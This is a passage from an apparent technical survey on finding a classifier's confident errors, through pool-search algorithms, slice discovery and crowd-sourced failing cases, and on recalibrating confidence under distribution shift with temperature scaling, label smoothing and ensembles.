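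| Confidence | Chance of an error | Reward for an error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.97 | 3% | 3.51 | 0.11 |

The search will therefore start near the threshold, much like uncertainty sampling. It moves to predictions made at 0.97 confidence only once it estimates that more than about 10% of them are wrong, over three times the 3% their confidence implies. If 8% were wrong, the classifier would be overconfident on those predictions, but the search would still select perfectly calibrated predictions at 0.65 first.

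The results fit this pattern. On Pang04 and Pang05, where overconfidence was highest just above the threshold, uncertainty sampling scored better than the facility-location search, even on the facility-location utility. An earlier version of the paper calls the two searches comparable on Pang05. On McAuley15 and Kaggle13, where the most confident predictions were more overconfident, the facility-location search usually scored better, though its results varied more from sample to sample.

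Maurer and Bennette also compared all four searches by their standardised discovery ratio, the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the classifier's confidences. On Pang04 and Pang05, the ratios were about equal. On Kaggle13, the median ratio of the facility-location search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of either the bandit or uncertainty sampling. The facility-location search may not have found more errors, because a search can also raise its ratio by labelling predictions with higher confidence.

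### Choosing a search

Each of the three proposed search methods does best on the measure its designers chose, at least on most of the data. Someone choosing among them should therefore first decide how they will use the errors.

A bookshop that wants to correct as many labels as possible should count all errors equally, even near-duplicates, because each mislabelled review needs correcting. Uncertainty sampling is the natural first choice, though a bandit may find more errors if they form groups that the shop's features can describe. A coverage search makes more sense for a developer choosing pictures to add to the training data, who needs a variety of errors. One misclassified white chihuahua may be enough to prompt the developer to collect a thousand pictures of light-coloured dogs. An insurer that relies on the stated probabilities needs to know where they are wrong, which favours a search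 for overconfidence.

The confidence threshold matters as much as the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.95, uncertainty sampling would start with predictions that a calibrated classifier gets wrong only 5% of the time, so finding a group with a 60% error rate would be a much bigger improvement than at 0.65. Results at 0.65 may therefore understate the value of a group-based search to someone who cares only about very confident errors.

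A small trial is unlikely to show which search is best for a particular pool. If two searches have true error-finding rates of 23% and 30% and each gets 50 labels, the worse one will often find more errors by chance. It is more sensible to choose a search by its purpose and reserve part of the budget for a random sample, which will show whether the search found more errors than random labelling would.

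### Help from a second model

The searches described so far use simple features such as single words or raw pixels. Dong and colleagues instead used features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Their method sorts the pictures into two clusters by these features and compares the clusters with the classifier's labels. If most of a cluster's members are labelled "cat", a member labelled "dog" is a suspected error. The oracle labels the suspected errors, the network trains on those labels, and the method repeats the comparison with the improved network's own predictions.

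On Kaggle13, this method found more errors than the bandit, the coverage search or uncertainty sampling. Cats and dogs are a favourable case, because ResNet-50 had been trained on many photographs of both. A pretrained network would help less with a task that its training images did not cover well. The method also had more trouble with the most confident errors. Its reported identification accuracy fell from 81% at a confidence threshold of 0.65 to 40% at 0.95.

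Dong and colleagues also tested oracles that make mistakes. When 30% of the oracle's answers were wrong, their method still found about 320 errors, compared with fewer than 200 for the coverage search. Even a low rate of oracle mistakes adds false errors to the count, which may lead a bandit to use more labels on the affected group.

In *Supervised Discovery of Unknown Unknowns through Test Sample Mining*, Wang, Abrahao and Kamar (2020) avoid budgeted oracle queries. They add an extra class to the training data, fill it with a random sample of the new inputs, and use cross-validation to find the inputs that belong in it. They report consistent improvements over their baselines, but the method requires retraining a model, so it doesn't suit someone who has bought a finished classifier.

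### Failing subgroups in embeddings

Most recent work calls a group of inputs with a high error rate an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines error slice discovery as finding coherent groups whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin. The methods usually compare inputs by their embeddings from a large pretrained model.

Slice discovery, unlike the search problem, starts with a labelled validation set, so the errors are already known. With 200 random labels and an error rate of 5%, a user would have about ten errors, too few to sort into groups. Slice discovery is therefore most useful to someone who already has a large labelled sample from the target domain.

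*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. One clusters the inputs, then has a person or a model describe each cluster. The other tags every input with attributes, such as "indoors" or "on a lead", then looks for combinations of tags with many errors. The second resembles Lakkaraju and colleagues' use of readable patterns. They also used confidence alongside features, and *AIA²* (2026), which concerns finding names in text, does something similar. It clusters examples by both their embeddings and the model's outputs, on the grounds that embeddings alone don't reflect the model's behaviour and outputs alone group unrelated inputs together.

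Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, tested several methods on data where they knew which subgroups a classifier tends to get wrong. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the difficult cases were cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In another, the difficult cases were land birds in front of water and water birds on land. The researchers matched each difficult subgroup to the discovered group that fitted it best. The table shows how much of that group really belonged to the subgroup, first among its ten most typical members and then among all of them:

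| Method | Cats and dogs, ten most typical | Cats and dogs, whole group | Birds, ten most typical | Birds, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 75% | 58% | 53% | 5% |
| GEORGE | 64% | 26% | 34% | 15% |
| HiBug2 | 40% | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| k-means | 12% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 7% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

Domino, which clusters image embeddings together with the true and predicted labels, did well on the most typical members of each group it found. On the birds, however, only 5% of the whole group belonged to the difficult subgroup. Looking at ten of the most typical pictures would show what the difficult birds have in common, but labelling the whole group to find more of them would waste most of the labels. K-means, which ignores errors, did badly on both datasets, so a good embedding is not enough to separate the difficult cases.

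CB-SLICE, the researchers' own method, scored between 76% and 91% on both measures for the cats and dogs. It needs concept annotations and a classifier that first predicts concepts a person can understand and then derives the label from them, so it can't be used on an arbitrary black-box classifier.

Even a perfectly identified subgroup may contain mostly correct predictions. Konforti and colleagues' classifier got about 80% of the land birds on water right, so labelling 100 of them would find about 20 errors, fewer than uncertainty sampling found in the illustrative pool of reviews. A named subgroup is still valuable because it suggests a cause of the errors, a benefit that an error count doesn't measure.

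Descriptions from a vision-language model can make such groups easier to interpret. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested this on a dog-breed classifier with 90% accuracy. They subtracted each breed's average embedding from the embeddings of its pictures, so that the clusters would reflect the surroundings more than the dog, and had GPT-5 mini describe each cluster. Some clusters were easy to recognise, such as dogs in snow and dogs on furniture.

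But 53% of the pictures, with about half of all the errors, did not fit into any cluster. The worst cluster had an accuracy of 71%, and its description mentioned blur and cluttered backgrounds. It contained only 14 pictures, with 4 errors where about 1.4 would be normal. A cluster that size would do at least this badly by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers looked at nine clusters. A searcher should label more pictures of the same kind before concluding that blur is the cause.

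The method found stronger effects more easily. When Alblas and colleagues damaged the pictures with artificial rain, snow, blur or bars, accuracy fell to 38%, and three clusters largely separated the kinds of damage. For pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos, the clusters mostly matched the videos. The researchers concede that existing metadata would have given the same information, so comparing error rates by camera, date and source is a sensible step before clustering.

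### Asking which errors belong together

An oracle can also judge whether an example belongs to a suspected group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few confirmed members and train a second classifier to recognise the rest. This classifier uses features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and the oracle checks another example at each step.

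The data were online comments labelled for toxicity, in predefined groups. Some groups were based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, and others on readers' reactions, such as disagreement. For the "disagree" group, the best setup reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of those available. Identity groups were easy to recognise with a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share distinctive words, while recognition of some reaction groups hardly improved within the first thousand labels.

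Uncertainty sampling worked best here. This is consistent with the objection that it misses confident errors, because the objection concerns the original classifier's uncertainty, while the experiment used that of a second classifier, which is still learning where the group ends. A searcher who has found a few white dogs could use the same approach to find the rest, however confident the original classifier is that they are cats. The experiment shows how to extend a known group with few labels, but not how to discover one.

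### When to stop

With a fixed budget, the search ends when the money runs out, whether or not important errors remain. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when the next case is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. They study AI agents, such as programs that write code, but their reasoning also applies to classifiers.

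Their starting point is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a species they have not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases checked

Suppose a random sample of 300 images confidently labelled "cat" includes nine white dogs, three foxes, one rabbit and one statue. Two kinds of error occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next image shows a new kind of error is about 2/300, or 0.7%. The chance that it shows a known kind is still about 4%, because finding these errors does not fix the classifier.

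To keep testers from stopping because of a lucky run, Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that has a chosen probability of holding at all steps at once. Testers can therefore check it as often as they like. On records of coding agents at work, this limit was tighter than a simple Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

The basic method needs a random sample of the data the system will be used on. An extension lets the tester sample from a different set of tasks, but the tester can't establish that a group is safe without labelling any cases from it. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides errors into kinds. If foxes, rabbits and statues all count as "not a cat or dog", no kind of error in the example occurs exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero with the same 300 labels.

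## Asking people to build or describe failing cases

Searching a pool can find errors only on inputs that the pool contains. If one web page in a million contains a certain kind of hate speech, a pool of 100,000 pages has about a 90% chance of containing none of it, no matter how an algorithm chooses which pages to label. People can look outside the pool or write an example themselves.

Even when the pool contains such cases, finding them can take a huge number of labels. Attenberg and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly labels 95% of hate-speech pages and 95% of other pages, on a web where 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic only works with 95% accuracy.) A random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. Checking only the pages it labels harmless hardly reduces the work,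 because about 19,000 pages remain.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues built a system called Beat the Machine, which pays people to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had trusted judges check the submissions. The system's first three designs had problems.

The first design paid one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. Players waited between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The second design showed them the classifier's label immediately. Players then collected the easiest errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hate speech, although the researchers mainly wanted hate speech that the classifier missed. Some players submitted random addresses and always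 claimed that the classifier was wrong.

The third design split the game into two tasks, one for each direction of error. If a player looking for missed hate speech submitted a page that the classifier had clearly flagged, the system could reject it at once.

The final design also scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for an error made at nearly 100% confidence, and less for errors made at lower confidence. They got a small bonus even for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as 60%.

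An example shows why the scaling matters. Suppose a player needs five minutes to find a doubtful error and fifteen to find a confident one. At a flat 50 cents per error, the player earns $6 an hour from doubtful errors and $2 from confident ones. If doubtful errors pay only 10 cents, the player earns $1.20 an hour from them and does better to look for confident ones.

The researchers compared the final design with a common quality check, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's score. An adult-content classifier had misclassified more than 25% of the pages players submitted, compared with 16% of the inspected pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. About a quarter of the errors players found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence, whereas the quality check mostly found errors made with low confidence.

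These yields are poor estimates of how often the classifiers fail in normal use. The quality check inspects far more low-confidence pages than a random sample would contain, which raises its yield above the natural error rate. The players' yield excludes pages they tried but didn't submit. If a player tries 50 pages, submits 10 and has 3 confirmed as errors, the yield is 30%, although only 6% of the pages tried produced a confirmed error.

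The players' yield was lower than one might expect, since they saw the classifier's label before submitting. Some may have wanted the small bonus for uncertain pages, and others may have disagreed with the judges about what counts as hate speech. A tester can't rely on players for the true label, because they are paid to disagree with the classifier.

### Whether the errors form a pattern

Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the errors the players had found, to check whether these were more than isolated oddities. The model had to distinguish offensive pages that the classifier had missed from harmless pages that it had flagged. It did well on errors held back from training, which suggests that the errors share features a model can learn. A model trained on pages from the quality check did less well, and neither model was much use on the other's pages. The researchers conclude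 that the players had found whole areas that the classifier gets wrong.

The test is weaker than it looks because the true label in a set of only errors is always the opposite of the classifier's label, so a new model can do well by learning the old classifier's rule in reverse. That rule is also easier to learn from confident errors, which lie far from the decision boundary, than from errors near it. A more convincing test would retrain the classifier on half of the errors players found and check whether it gets the other half right without getting worse on other examples. Attenberg and colleagues leave retraining to later work, and they warn that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can badly damage it.

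### Editing a text until it breaks a rule

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combine human invention with a search through a pool. Their method first learns short rules that approximate when a classifier confidently predicts the critical class. For positive film reviews, a rule might be

contains "best" and does not contain "bad" → positive

A worker then sees a rule and a matching review that the classifier has confidently labelled positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to edit it to make it negative while still fitting the rule. For example, "The best film of the year" could become "The best part of this film is the end." A classifier that adds up word weights may well still label the new version positive. Workers who can't think of an edit can reject the task.

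Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages labelled as spam or not. They removed one cluster of examples from each training set to create errors. Each error found counted as 1, minus a penalty for the worker's action. The total was higher than for Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit search by 67.5% for film reviews, 32.1% for food reviews and 68.5% for text messages.

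The comparison favours editing, because an error that workers write counts as much as a real one, and the bandit search can only find real ones. Suppose the bandit search finds 30 real errors, while the workers find 25 and write another 25. Ignoring costs, the workers' total is 67% higher even though they found fewer real errors. In the experiments, real and written errors each made up a substantial part of the workers' total.

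The method also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but this made no large difference compared with choosing at random, possibly because workers could write a counterexample to almost any rule, so few rules were much better than others.

Workers did much better when shown a rule than when shown none, except on the film reviews. The rules there had a precision of 61%, so the classifier did not give a confident "positive" to about four in ten texts that fitted them. A worker could therefore follow the rule and still fail to fool the classifier. Short rules about single words would probably describe a large language model even less well, since it also uses word order and context.

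### Finding failing pictures

Few people can produce a realistic photograph on request, though most can write a film review. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), call it unrealistic to ask workers to make failing images and say that even searching the web for them is hard. Image generators have since made it easier to create such images, though a generated picture may differ from a real photograph. The image studies covered here ask people to search an existing collection or describe its pictures.

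In CATS4ML, a public competition that Aroyo and Paritosh describe, participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of photographs, for pictures that classifiers would get wrong on one of 24 labels. A picture scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label. The organisers wanted unaltered photographs because these reveal failures in everyday use better than pictures manipulated to fool a network.

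*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that the competition received 13,000 submissions, which the organisers used to compile a list of failure modes and a test set. That figure counts submissions, not confirmed errors. Averaging over several models favours mistakes that most of them share, so someone testing a single classifier should score pictures against that classifier alone.

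Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, studied what makes such pictures difficult, using 23 of the competition's classes. An algorithm picked out 10,000 pictures likely to be unusual, and people judged 1,925 of them to be atypical for their class. The researchers listed 20 possible reasons for a picture being atypical and labelled a sample of 220 atypical pictures with them, often giving more than one reason. In 60% the object was in an unusual setting, in 36% it appeared in an unusual medium, such as a photograph of a photograph, and in 21% most of it was hidden.

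Three image classifiers were right on 56–64% of the typical pictures but only 23–43% of the atypical ones. These accuracies don't show how many of the errors were confident. A picture that looks odd to people can be easy for a classifier. One photograph labelled "firefighter" showed only a small helicopter against smoke. People found it atypical, but the classifier got it right because it had learned to associate smoke with firefighters.

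### Describing what a classifier has missed

Describing an error can help find others like it. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked workers to pick out the objects that identify a room in a picture. Workers also named the objects in the areas that a heat map highlighted as having most influenced the classifier. In one example, the classifier had labelled a kitchen as a conference room, relying on a chair and the ceiling rather than the microwave, oven, counter and sink.

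Workers described 300 pictures from each of two datasets. The method then flagged other confident predictions on similar pictures as likely errors. The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged pictures that really were errors, and recall, the share of all errors that the method flagged. They combined the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one comparison, the method had a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.65. The bandit search had a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.38 and an F1 of 0.47. Overall, the method's F1 was 31% higher than the bandit's. The method had the best F1 in all eight comparisons, though in one of them the bandit found a larger share of the errors.

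The researchers planted the cause of most of the errors. For instance, they kept beds out of the training pictures of every class except "bedroom", so that the classifier would label any picture containing a bed as a bedroom. An error caused by one object is easy to describe in words, so the method may do less well on errors caused by lighting or camera angle. It also found some errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms that the classifier labeled as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter.

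Asking workers both what identifies the room and what influenced the classifier improved precision and recall by only about 5% over asking the second question alone. A tester with little money could start with just that question.

Han and colleagues instead used captions written by people to find suspect predictions. They trained a classifier on pictures of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on pictures that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. For each picture the classifier labelled confidently, they made two lists of the most similar pictures, one using a neural network and the other using the captions. If the lists differed greatly, they treated the prediction as suspect. Each round, they added 100 suspect pictures to the training data, with labels taken from the captions.

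Adding only pictures from the three missing classes raised accuracy from 46% to 83% by the fifth round. A user wouldn't normally know which classes are missing, and without that knowledge accuracy took ten rounds to reach 82%. Confidence in the remaining errors also fell, so an ordinary check of low-confidence predictions would catch more of them.

The method takes a lot of work unless the captions already exist, as they did in this study. Choosing 100 pictures requires captions from five people for each of the roughly 1,000 test pictures. Anyone who has five captions that mention a giraffe already knows the true label and can compare it with the classifier's. The selection was also not very selective in the first round without knowledge of the missing classes. Of the 100 pictures chosen, 55 came from those classes, which made up about half of the test set.

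### Writing new cases for retraining

People and language models can also write failing cases to repair a classifier. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared crowd workers with GPT-3.5 on three text tasks, including sentiment in IMDb film reviews.

The researchers altered reviews automatically to make a classifier fail, by replacing words or changing characters. In one review, "haphazard" became "thoughtless". A worker or GPT-3.5 saw both versions and proposed a reason for the error, or a different pattern that might cause similar errors, then wrote and labelled a new review that fitted the proposed pattern. The researchers added 500 such reviews to the 25,000 in the training set and retrained the classifier.

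The table shows how many errors the classifiers made with confidence of at least 0.65 on altered test reviews. For comparison, the researchers also retrained each classifier on errors it had already made, with the labels corrected.

| Classifier and alteration | Before | Corrected errors added | GPT-3.5's reviews added | Workers' reviews added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, words replaced | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
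| BERT, characters changed | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| Llama 2, words replaced | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| Llama 2, characters changed | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |

New reviews helped more than corrected errors in every row, and GPT-3.5's reviews did better than the workers' in three of the four. Across all three tasks, the researchers report an average reduction of 22% with GPT-3.5 and 16% with workers. Much of that gap comes from one task, judging whether a sentence answers a question, which had the most errors and which several workers misunderstood. If each of the twelve comparisons counts equally, the averages are 23% with GPT-3.5 and 22% with workers.

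The difference in cost is much clearer, since the 168 workers cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5 cost $46 for the same amount of text. Workers occasionally found changes that the model did not, such as replacing "June 15" with "John 15", which turns a date into a Bible reference.

Label quality is a concern with both. The automatic checks removed very short texts and texts unlike the training data, but they didn't test whether the labels were right. One of GPT-3.5's reviews calls a film's hero a hypocrite and discusses his motives without giving any opinion of the film. Neither "positive" nor "negative" is clearly correct, so either label will teach the classifier something arbitrary. Having a second person label the new texts without seeing the first label would catch many such cases.

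GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably write better reviews. Language models now also do some of the describing that workers did in the image studies, as GPT-5 mini did for Alblas and colleagues' dog pictures.

### From invented cases to real ones

Lippmann and colleagues report these reductions for reviews that a program altered to cause errors. Before retraining, BERT was right on about 95% of the 12,500 unaltered test reviews, so it made at most about 650 errors on them, confident or not. The alterations must therefore have caused most of the 1,882 confident errors in the first row. Retraining made the classifier more resistant to the alterations but barely changed its accuracy on unaltered reviews. Someone who has moved a classifier from electronics reviews to book reviews would need to repeat the test on real book reviews.

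A text written from scratch may also be unlike anything a customer would write. In Contradict the Machine, workers edit real texts, which keeps more of the original wording, but a worker who must include "best" and avoid "bad" may still write an odd sentence.

An invented case shows that an error is possible but not how often it happens. To find out, a tester can search real data for similar cases. Suppose someone at the bookshop invents the review "The best part of this book is the end", and the classifier calls it positive. The shop can search its 10,000 reviews for "best part" and "best thing about". If 40 reviews match, the shop can label those by hand, and might find 25 real errors, all negative reviews that the classifier called positive. If a pattern occurs in none of 3,000 randomly chosen reviews, it almost certainly affects no more than about one review in a thousand, and the shop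 can spend its money on other problems.

Han and colleagues describe a 2020 extension of Beat the Machine that partly automates this step. People name the patterns they see in a set of errors, and a second classifier trained on those patterns looks for more errors of the same kind.

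## Recalibrating confidence for shifted data

Retraining on failing cases can correct a classifier's labels. Recalibration takes less work and usually changes only the classifier's confidence, so that it matches accuracy more closely. If the classifier is overconfident, recalibration lowers its confidence. The wrong labels remain, but some drop below the confidence threshold, and a person may then check them.

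### Temperature scaling

The most common method divides every raw score z by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax or sigmoid:

new probabilities = softmax(z / T)

With two classes, a score of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95. Dividing the score by a temperature of 2 lowers it to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The same class keeps the highest score, so the label does not change.

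To choose T, the user takes labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and finds the value that gives their true labels the highest probability overall. Suppose a classifier gives every review a score of 3 or −3 and is right on 82% of the held-back source reviews. The correct temperature is then 2. If the classifier is right on only 65% of reviews in the target domain, the correct temperature there is 4.8. If the user keeps the source temperature, the classifier's confidence is still 0.82, which is 0.17 too high.

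Temperature scaling hardly changes a classifier that is well calibrated on source data, because the fitted temperature is close to 1. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to sort pictures into broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from training. With 25 categories, a ResNet-50 was right on 91% of pictures of familiar subtypes, with an average confidence of 93%. On new subtypes, its accuracy fell to 61%, but its average confidence fell only to 82%. Recalibrating on familiar subtypes reduced the difference in calibration error between familiar and new subtypes but did not remove it.

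One proposed remedy is to fit the temperature on artificially altered source pictures. In the same experiment, the researchers damaged pictures of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. Confidence fell by 18.6 points on the damaged pictures but by only 10.8 on the new subtypes, which suggests that a temperature fitted to the damaged pictures would leave the classifier overconfident on the new subtypes.

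*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed one model's expected calibration error (ECE) on cloudy images, which was 0.403 with the fitted temperature and 0.400 without it.

A temperature fitted on source data can also make calibration worse after a shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Temperature scaling corrected this well on the source domain, lowering ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But it did so by raising confidence, and a shift tends to make a network overconfident. Temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, another of the three, by 0.018 on heavily damaged pictures and by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged ones. When a shift is expected and the fitted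 temperature is below 1, it may be better to leave the confidence unchanged.

### Why the order stays the same

In a two-class task, confidence depends only on the size of the score, and dividing all scores by the same number keeps them in order. The white dog and the light-coloured cat, which both had a score of 3, now get a confidence of 0.82. A confident error that ranked above a correct prediction before recalibration still ranks above it afterwards.

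Temperature scaling therefore changes which predictions count as confident in the same way as moving the threshold. With a temperature of 2, the predictions above 0.65 after recalibration are exactly those that were above 0.775 before it. For a threshold of 0.95, the equivalent is 0.997. The number of confident errors falls, but every correct prediction between the two thresholds also stops counting as confident.

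With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence. A picture with scores of 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with scores of 10, 8 and 8 has 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, because the second picture has two other labels with scores close to the highest. This reversal happens without any new evidence about which predicted label is wrong.

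Other post-hoc methods (those applied after training) are more flexible than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with a step function. It sets the confidence for each range of scores to the accuracy observed there, and merges neighbouring ranges if the higher one would otherwise get a lower confidence. Platt scaling, in its usual two-class form, multiplies the score by one number and adds another, and the added number can change labels. For example, if positive reviews fall from 50% to 10% under pure label shift, the correction subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2, from every score. A score of 1.5 becomes −0.7, and the label changes from "positive" to "negative".

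Density-aware calibration sets a different temperature for each input according to its distance from the nearest training examples in the network's feature space.

### Training a classifier to be less confident

Developers can also limit confidence during training. **Label smoothing** replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct label with a slightly lower one. For C classes and a smoothing strength λ, the target is

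(1 − λ) × original target + λ / C

With two classes and λ = 0.05, the target is 0.975 for the correct label and 0.025 for the other. A score of about 3.7 matches this target, whereas with a target of 1, a larger score always lowers the loss.

**Entropy regularisation** rewards the network for spreading its probability over the labels by subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the training loss. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.13, while 0.82 and 0.18 have 0.47, so the second pair reduces the loss more. Focal loss, a third method, gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

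Lowering a classifier's confidence can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibration in One Go* (2026), label smoothing lowered the AUROC for this task from 0.93 to 0.81 on one set of pictures and from 0.87 to 0.68 on another, but raised it from 0.71 to 0.76 on a third. A user who also wants to reject unfamiliar inputs should test both calibration and detection.

### A comparison of 420 networks

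Roschewitz and colleagues compared these methods on eight image tasks with natural shifts. Besides the tissue, retina and chest X-ray images described earlier, they used:

- mammograms from different scanners
- animal photographs from camera traps in new places
- two sets of broad object classes with new subgroups
- a task with 345 classes in which photographs give way to clip art, paintings and sketches

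They trained six network architectures from scratch on each task and also fine-tuned four foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. They trained each network in five ways: ordinary training, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, both together, and focal loss. This produced 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. They then applied ten post-hoc methods, some of them variants of one another.

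The most effective change for a single network was to add texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten source images. The textures belonged to none of the classes, so the researchers gave every label the same target probability for these images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with the added textures gave the most consistent results.

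Suppose, for example, that a two-class classifier gives every picture a score of 3 or −3 and is right on 953 of 1,000 held-back pictures, so the correct temperature is 1. The user adds 100 textures with a target of 0.5 for each label, and the classifier also scores these 3 or −3. The average target for the predicted label is now (953 + 50) / 1,100 = 0.91, and the fitted temperature rises to 1.28. On shifted pictures with an accuracy of 85%, overconfidence falls from 0.10 to 0.06, but on source pictures the classifier becomes underconfident by 0.04.

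Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off in practice on five of the eight tasks, where better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the source domain. A user who receives mostly familiar data may not want to make that trade-off.

Energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data, computes a separate temperature for each input from the overall size of its raw scores. Its designers reported excellent results on artificially damaged pictures, but only their method used unrelated images, while the simpler methods they compared it with did not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave every method the same unrelated images, they found no significant difference between the methods, so the advantage appears to come from the images rather than the more elaborate formula. Density-aware calibration, also designed for shift, helped substantially on mammograms,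 made some methods worse on tissue images, and changed little on many other tasks.

Before post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two sets of broad object classes, the error was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone. After post-hoc calibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary training, so a user who can recalibrate has little reason to retrain for better calibration.

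Fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever post-hoc method the researchers used. Larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, so size does not explain the difference. Recalibration still helped the fine-tuned models, and temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best calibration averaged over source and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

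Pretraining on a smaller scale offers less protection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, to find tumours in tissue images. With ordinary training, the transformers had calibration errors between 16% and 18% on the shifted test images.

**Ensembles.** Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of three networks at a time. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower error on shifted data than scaling the average, but scaling the average was better on source data for five tasks.

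A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. On source data this can leave the ensemble underconfident, since the majority is often right. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence, which would have offset the overconfidence caused by a shift. Adding unrelated images often made the ensembles worse, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough.

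### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 claim better calibration under shift, but many of the tests use artificial damage. The blurring method of Zhang and colleagues is one of the more thoroughly tested, with results on both damaged pictures and natural shifts. Their comparison also includes AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted pictures. The table shows calibration errors on shifted data:

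| Shifted data | Ordinary training | Ordinary training plus temperature | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged pictures, 10 classes | 23.5% | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Damaged pictures, 100 classes | 41.2% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 12.2% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Camera traps in new places | 15.0% | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| Satellite images, other times and regions | 41.9% | 5.7% | 48.7% |

Without temperature scaling, AugMix did much better than ordinary training when the test images were corrupted, but worse on all three natural shifts. Anyone relying on only the first two rows would have chosen the wrong method for a new hospital.

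Temperature scaling did surprisingly well on the natural shifts. This is compatible with its failure on cloudy satellite images, because a temperature fitted on source data can remove overconfidence already present in the source domain, but not what the shift adds. On damaged pictures with 200 classes, however, temperature scaling raised the error of ordinary training from 25.8% to 36.2%.

Temperature scaling both methods can remove much of a new method's advantage over an older one. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three styles of picture, such as photographs and clip art, and tested them on a fourth. Their method had a calibration error of 20.4%, compared with 36.5% for ordinary training. After temperature scaling, the errors were 13.9% and 15.1%. The new method's lead shrank from about 16 percentage points to about 1, and both networks remained badly calibrated.

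Xie and colleagues' method saves a copy of the network from early in training, when its calibration is best, and penalises later changes that move the predictions away from that copy's. In the earlier test of Llama3-8B on everyday knowledge, the method had a calibration error of 12.5%, compared with 25.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 21.8% for label smoothing and 19.5% for focal loss. The main comparison does not include temperature scaling, so it does not show how much of the gain a simpler fix would have achieved. The image tests of calibration under shift use only artificially damaged images.

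*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a method designed for covariate shift. Its tests include natural shifts and simulated data in which the centre of a cloud of points moves. The simulation is a fair test of the theory, but it assumes that the right label for a given input stays the same, which is often untrue of words such as "lightweight".

### Recalibration from examples in a prompt

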